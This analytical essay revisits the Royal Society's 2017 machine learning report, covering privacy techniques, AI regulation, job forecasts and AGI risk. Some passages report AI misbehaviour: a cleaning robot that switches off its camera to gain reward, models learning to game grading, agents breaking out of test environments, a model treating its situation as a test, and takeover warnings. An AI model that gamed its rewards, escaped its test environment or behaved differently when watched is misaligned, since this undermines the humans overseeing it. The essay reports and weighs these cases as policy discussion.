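Surrogates are also a problem for privacy. Removing names from a database may not hide the people in it, for much the same reason that removing ethnicity may not hide ethnicity. The working group mentioned a US politician whose health records were identified this way. He was William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, matched supposedly anonymous hospital data with the voter register for his home city. Both included date of birth, sex and postcode.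 Six voters shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode.

Machine learning can also infer facts that nobody recorded. The group cited a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel that predicted people's sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion, politics, intelligence and gender from their Facebook Likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. Even with that accuracy, a large share of the men it labelled gay could be straight, because most men are. Being wrongly labelled can also hurt someone.

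In November 2016 the insurer Admiral announced a plan to analyse the Facebook posts and Likes of customers aged 17 to 21 and estimate how safely they would drive. The plan was to offer a discount, but young drivers who kept their posts private would have paid more than those who qualified. Facebook blocked the plan, but as a private company it could have decided to allow it.

Consent offers little protection here. The working group reported that up to 33% of people claim they usually read a website's terms and conditions, while server records suggest that 1% do. Even careful readers can't foresee every later use of their data. One person's consent can also reduce another person's privacy. Volunteers in the Likes study chose to reveal their own traits, but anyone with the resulting model could use it to infer the traits of people who had revealed only what they liked.

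### Adding noise and computing on encrypted data

The working group described two technical protections. Differential privacy adds random noise so that results reveal very little about any one person. Formally, a random method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Changing one person's record can therefore make a result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

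Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader then answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

If 350 of 1,000 people answer "yes", the researchers can estimate the share of evaders, p, by solving 0.35 = 0.25 + 0.5p, which gives 20%. They can't be sure whether any individual is an evader, though a "yes" raises the probability from 20% to about 43%. The noise also widens the margin of error from about 2.5 percentage points to about 6.

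Differential privacy would not have prevented the inferences from Facebook Likes, because it limits only the effect of one person's record on the results. A link between certain Likes and sexual orientation would appear whether or not any particular volunteer took part.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. In a simplified example, a hospital could hide the numbers 52 and 61 by adding the secret numbers 1,000 and 3,000. A computing company receives 1,052 and 3,061 and returns their sum, 4,113. The hospital subtracts 4,000 and gets 113, the correct total. Real schemes use much stronger mathematics and allow both addition and multiplication, which can be combined into very complicated calculations. They protect the data from the computing company, but they don't restrict what the hospital does with the answer.

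The group said research on both methods was at an early stage and limited to very simple calculations. Google and Apple were already using differential privacy to collect statistics from browsers and phones, though mostly for simple counts. The US Census Bureau later applied it to the 2020 census, with an ε of about 17 for its main population tables. The formal guarantee is weak, because e^17 is about 24 million, compared with 3 in the coin-flip survey, even if the protection in practice is better than this worst case. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model it had trained entirely with differential privacy. It performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

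Homomorphic encryption is used every day for narrow tasks. Since 2024, for example, iPhones have used it to identify landmarks in photographs with help from Apple's servers, without showing Apple the photographs. It remains much slower than computing on unencrypted data.

### Rules for data and rules for algorithms

The working group opposed a governance framework or regulator for machine learning as a whole, for three reasons. Machine learning algorithms are just computer programs, and governing every use of programming would be clumsy and intrusive. Most uses of machine learning, such as running a warehouse or planning a journey, are uncontroversial. The difficult questions depend on context, so transport regulators should deal with driverless cars, medical regulators with diagnosis and financial regulators with lending. The group accepted that some sectors might need new rules.

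The report recommended, however, a new framework for data in every sector, to determine which data an organisation may use, for what purpose and in what combinations. For example, a data governance body could decide whether a lender may use a particular dataset for mortgage decisions, regardless of whether the lender then trains a decision tree or a neural network.

The British Academy and the Royal Society developed the idea in *Data management and use*, a joint report of June 2017. It proposed human flourishing as the overarching principle and called for a new body to steward data governance as a whole, alongside the existing regulators. The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, but as an adviser without enforcement powers.

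The three arguments against governing machine learning apply almost as well to data. People use data at least as widely as machine learning, most uses are uncontroversial, and a hospital's records raise different questions from a shop's. The best reason for treating data differently is that they move between sectors. In the loyalty-card case that worried the participant in Huddersfield, no sector's regulator would see everywhere the data went. Machine learning systems in 2017 were mostly built for one job, so this problem hardly arose for them.

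### When one model serves every sector

A bank, a hospital and a recruitment agency may now all build on the same language model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes the most advanced AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes. It also reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. No sector regulator is an obvious choice to deal with such incidents.

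The working group's premise still holds for many decisions. A mortgage refusal is a matter for financial regulators even if a general-purpose model produced it. But if the fault is in the model, each regulator sees only the effects in its own sector and may have no authority over the developer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent the harm. It calls British law on AI "patchy and confused" and recommends an AI Bill and a new regulator.

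Lawmakers can set duties for the developers of a small number of very capable models and leave most computer programs, such as spam filters, alone. This would largely meet the group's objection to governing all programming.

The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It bans some practices, sets strict rules for high-risk uses, requires transparency for others and leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated. The high-risk uses include sorting CVs and scoring people's credit. The European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*, gives as one reason for new legislation that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models according to their capabilities, whatever sector their customers are in.

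Much of the Act has yet to take effect. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard for the high-risk rules had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing updated that month. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mainly gained time.

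Britain remains close to the working group's position. It has no general AI statute and relies on existing laws, including those on data protection, equality and employment. Ministers have become less sure that these laws are enough. A government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient". Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

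A British AI Bill still has no timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants common international principles first and hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. In its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the government again stressed the role of specialist regulators.

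The working group favoured sector regulators because they understood their own fields. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight in early December for a different reason. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* reports that he warned tighter rules could make it harder for Britain to use the advanced American systems it depends on. He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release. But sector regulators' expertise is of limited use if they can't examine the models organisations in their sector use.

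## What the report expected for jobs and human-level AI

Software can reduce the number of jobs available even if hiring systems treat every applicant fairly. Participants in the 2016 public dialogue often raised the fear of job losses, although the facilitators had not introduced it. Earlier machines had replaced particular groups, such as car workers, but participants thought machine learning was versatile enough to cause mass unemployment.

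The Royal Society's working group listed four forecasts and made none of its own. The four came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford; Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England; Melanie Arntz and two colleagues, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; and the accountancy firm PwC.

| Forecaster | Figure for the UK | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
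| Frey and Osborne | 35% of jobs | Jobs with more than a 66% chance of automation over the coming decades |
| Haldane | Up to 15 million jobs | Jobs that machines could take over in the coming decades |
| Arntz and colleagues | 10% of jobs | Jobs in which machines could already do over 70% of the tasks |
| PwC | Up to 30% of jobs | Jobs open to automation by the 2030s |

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) points out that Haldane's figure was nearly half of all British jobs at the time, even though his research was similar to Frey and Osborne's. Much of the gap comes from how they counted. Frey and Osborne counted the jobs whose probability of automation was above a threshold. Haldane multiplied the number of jobs in each occupation by the probability of automation and added up the results. Suppose 35 of every 100 jobs have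 a 90% chance of automation and the other 65 have a 25% chance. The first method gives 35 jobs, and the second gives 35 × 0.9 + 65 × 0.25, or about 48.

The 35% figure came from machine learning. Frey and Osborne, with other researchers, judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, and an algorithm learned from those examples to estimate the probability of automation for more than 600 others. They considered only what was technically possible. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte, which published the British figure, told MPs that the estimate left out resistance to change, the difficulty of installing the technology, and whether a machine would cost less than a person.

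### One job counted two ways

Imagine 100 bookkeepers who each work 40 hours a week. Eighty of them spend 24 hours entering and checking figures and 16 hours advising clients and chasing late payments. The other twenty spend 32 hours on figures and 8 with clients. New software can do all the work on figures and none of the rest.

Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, so if they gave bookkeeping a high probability, they would count all 100 jobs as at risk. Arntz and colleagues used workers' own accounts of their tasks. The software can do 60% of the work in eighty of these jobs and 80% in the other twenty, so with a threshold of 70% they would count only 20. (This doesn't explain all the disagreement. PwC also used data on individual workers' tasks, but with a different statistical model, and its figure was three times as high.)

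We can't tell from either count how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs. The software leaves people with 1,440 of the 4,000 weekly hours of work, enough for 36 full-time posts. If clients want no more bookkeeping than before, employers could cut 64 posts, over three times the number in the task count. If lower prices bring in nearly three times as much business, all 100 bookkeepers could stay and spend their time with clients.

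The working group concluded that in the short and medium term machine learning would in many settings take over parts of jobs, not entire roles, and that the total effect on employment was uncertain. The evidence supported both conclusions, but the first doesn't mean that jobs are safe. In the example, the software can't do any bookkeeper's whole job, but most of the bookkeepers could still be out of work. The group did say that some people might be displaced, and it cited an estimate that technology had displaced more than 800,000 British jobs between 2001 and 2015 and created over 3.5 million. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the MPs that people already disagreed about whether AI would follow the same pattern.

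### What has happened to employment

Mass unemployment has not happened. About 34 million people were in work in the UK in 2025, roughly 2 million more than in 2017. But the forecasts extended into the 2030s, and some recent studies have found fewer jobs for people starting their careers.

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London compared British firms by how much of their work language models could do. After the release of ChatGPT, the more exposed firms cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same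 occupations had seen no such decline.

Other researchers found almost no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on pay or hours. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

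These findings may be compatible. If firms keep their staff but hire fewer beginners, the effect will be hard to see in the pay of people who already have jobs or in the economy as a whole. All four studies also use data from before the systems of 2026, which can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The studies are therefore weak evidence about how those systems will affect employment.

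The British figures are especially hard to interpret because recruitment is weak across the economy. Norman (2026), in *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*, reports that Clare Lombardelli, who helps to set interest rates at the Bank, described the jobs market as "stuck in low gear". When employers stop recruiting for any reason, people looking for a first job suffer most. A fall in graduate vacancies is therefore poor evidence that AI is to blame, unless occupations exposed to AI do worse than others. Klein Teeselink tried to make that comparison.

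If the studies that found harm are right, MPs in 2016 were worried about the wrong age group. Chris Green asked Nick Jennings, who was representing the working group, about white-collar workers who lose their jobs at 50 and can't retrain. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's record, Jennings expected AI to augment professional work and people to retrain throughout their careers. Deloitte had also told the committee that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. Software developers don't obviously fit that prediction. The working group did better, warning that automation was spreading beyond routine work to occupations once thought relatively safe.

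### Who receives the productivity dividend

The working group expected machine learning to make the economy more productive and called the gain a "productivity dividend". At one extreme, it wrote, most of the gain could go to a few people or companies while others lost jobs or income. At the other, society could deliberately spread the gain, perhaps directing more to people the technology had harmed.

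Suppose each of the 100 bookkeepers earns £30,000 a year, or £3 million in total. With 36 bookkeepers and £300,000 of software, the same work costs £1.38 million, which leaves a dividend of £1.62 million. The employers' owners could keep it as profit, clients could receive it through lower prices, or the remaining staff could get higher pay. The government could tax some of it and support the 64 people who lost their jobs.

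The group recommended that society give "urgent consideration" to sharing the benefits. It didn't say who should act or recommend a tax, a benefit, a wage policy or any other specific means of redistribution. Its detailed proposals were about skills: machine learning in the school curriculum, a government-funded programme of masters courses and more places for PhD students. It called building skills a "no regrets" step, useful whatever happened to employment. That is reasonable, since a bookkeeper who learns to run the software has a better chance of being among the 36, but training all 100 would not create more posts or redistribute any of the £1.62 million.

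Ideas for redistribution were easy to find at the time. For instance, Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The Royal Society could have compared tax policies, as it did with the models of legal liability. As a scientific academy, it may have had good reasons not to choose between the policies, particularly with no economist in the working group.

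British policy still emphasises skills and research. In a written answer on 30 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026), the minister Andrew Western described free AI training for every adult and an aim of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. The government is also putting another £23 million into an AI Economics Institute, which will study how the effects differ between regions, generations and social groups. An MP had asked how the government was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs, but the answer contained no estimate of jobs lost or gained. Mughal and Zafar (2026), in *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis*, argue that skills policy will not be enough. Training can help young people compete for first jobs only if employers are offering them.

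### "Still some time from being delivered"

The report's opening chapter has one short passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The working group wrote that AGI was "still some time from being delivered" and that nobody could be clear when it would be possible. Donnelly had already called it "still some time from being developed" in a letter to MPs from the Royal Society (2016), dated 27 April. Both passages were meant to turn the reader's attention from AGI, which had a lot of media coverage, to the narrower systems already in use.

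"Some time" could mean five years or fifty. Jennings made a stronger claim in May 2016, telling the committee that general AI was "an extremely long way away". When an MP asked about the film *Terminator*, in which a weapons system turns on humanity, Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime".

Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave evidence later in the same session. He said that, across several surveys, the average AI expert saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. Even so, if the experts were roughly right, there was a small chance of human-level AI within the working group's ten-year period.

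### How close the report came to catastrophic risk

The chapters on society and research do not discuss human extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Four passages in the report come closest to these subjects.

The report's first chapter lists limitations of machine learning, including a lack of common sense and a poor understanding of what people intend. People who reach the edge of their expertise fall back on common sense and usually avoid serious damage. The group wrote that machine learning systems had no such fallback, so they might fail in a "serious or brittle manner". It thought their poor understanding of intent would be a problem for robot helpers and driverless cars.

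A third passage, in the research chapter, describes a business that aims only to maximise profit. If its data show that angry people buy more of some product, it may promote stories that make people angry. For example, if 2% of readers buy something after a calm story and 2.6% after an infuriating one, a system rewarded for sales will learn to choose the infuriating story. This can happen without any malfunction or intent to anger people, because nobody included readers' wellbeing in the system's goal. Researchers who worry about catastrophe fear the same kind of mistake in a system powerful enough to resist correction. The group used the example only to illustrate undesirable influence over people.

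The fourth passage is a single sentence proposing research on "safety and control" to deal with unintended consequences. It ends a section about cyber-attacks, just after a call to keep systems under the control of their "rightful user". The group was mainly thinking of hackers taking control, not of systems that no user could control. The section is headed "Security and control", but the recommendations cover only security. IBTimes UK listed "Humans will always be in control" among the key points of its article on the report, but the wording was its own and it did not quote Donnelly saying so.

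In October 2016, six months before the working group reported, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee mentioned two examples of research on controlling AI systems. Google DeepMind, whose chief executive was a member of the working group, was working with Oxford academics on a way to interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid interruption. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities, was the other example. It describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might learn to switch off its camera.

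### Present harms and distant ones

The working group had good reasons to concentrate on narrow systems. Biased hiring software and misleading medical predictions could harm people straight away, and regulators could act on them. The project was meant to cover only the next five to ten years. Talk of killer robots could also crowd out other concerns. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, told the committee that too much science fiction would distract from the effects on jobs and growth. Much of the research the group recommended would also be useful for more powerful systems. Cotton-Barratt himself wanted more work on making AI's decisions transparent.

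In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written evidence to the same inquiry, the philosopher Huw Price argued against postponing the long-term problem because it seemed too hard, too much like science fiction or less pressing than others. Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew on the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good had estimated that an ultra-intelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be good or bad. Price argued that nobody knew how many steps remained before AGI, but companies and governments would keep taking them because each would be valuable commercially or for security.

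Cotton-Barratt conceded that it is usually too early to study the dangers of a technology that doesn't exist, since researchers learn more from systems they can examine. He made an exception for AGI because its effects could be so extreme. Reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in line with human interests would be easy or hard, and he thought it unwise to assume it would be easy. He also advised MPs to write rules that would still work if AI became radically more capable.

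I find Price and Cotton-Barratt's case stronger on this point. -

The report looked ten years ahead, so it had reason to say little about when AGI might arrive. But that horizon was a weak reason to ignore preparation for AGI, because the work might need to start within the decade. If a safety problem takes fifteen years to solve and AGI is twenty years away, researchers have to start within five years to solve it in time.

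Robohub reported that in a British Science Association poll in March 2016, 36% of people said AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60% expected it to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. The association had not linked to the full survey, so readers could not check the wording. The Royal Society held its public dialogue in the same month, using case studies such as health, marketing and transport. Discussing driverless cars naturally leads people to worry about unemployment but not extinction, so participants were unlikely to bring up extinction. Its absence from the dialogue's four themes of concern is therefore poor evidence that people weren't worried about it.

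Price wanted a permanent body to advise the government on AI's long-term future. The committee recommended a standing commission with a broader remit, but the government did not set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI until 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Safety* (2023) describes a panel the Royal Society held a week before that year's global summit, where speakers discussed risks from privacy to a possible "existential threat".

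### The argument in late 2026

"Narrow AI" no longer describes the leading systems. One model can write software, draft a contract and prove a theorem. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, and that OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. AI is also becoming good at AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. People still disagree about whether any of this amounts to AGI, but Jennings's view that it was an "extremely long way away" now looks mistaken.

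Some prominent researchers now expect danger very soon. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading, much like the robot that switches off its camera. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia reported both warnings in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the evidence can't firmly establish a timeline as short as three years.

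Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations change slowly. They also argue that a capable system is not automatically a powerful one, because people decide what it may do. They expect that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions, where dangerous faults should show up, before anyone trusts it with important ones.

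This argument works well for hospitals and banks, which have reasons to be cautious, but is less convincing for the companies that build the models, where AI already writes most of the code. It also assumes that a system's behaviour in small tasks and tests reliably predicts its later behaviour, and that people can confine the system in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers have found a model privately treating its situation as a test, and MPs have reported AI agents breaking out of test environments.
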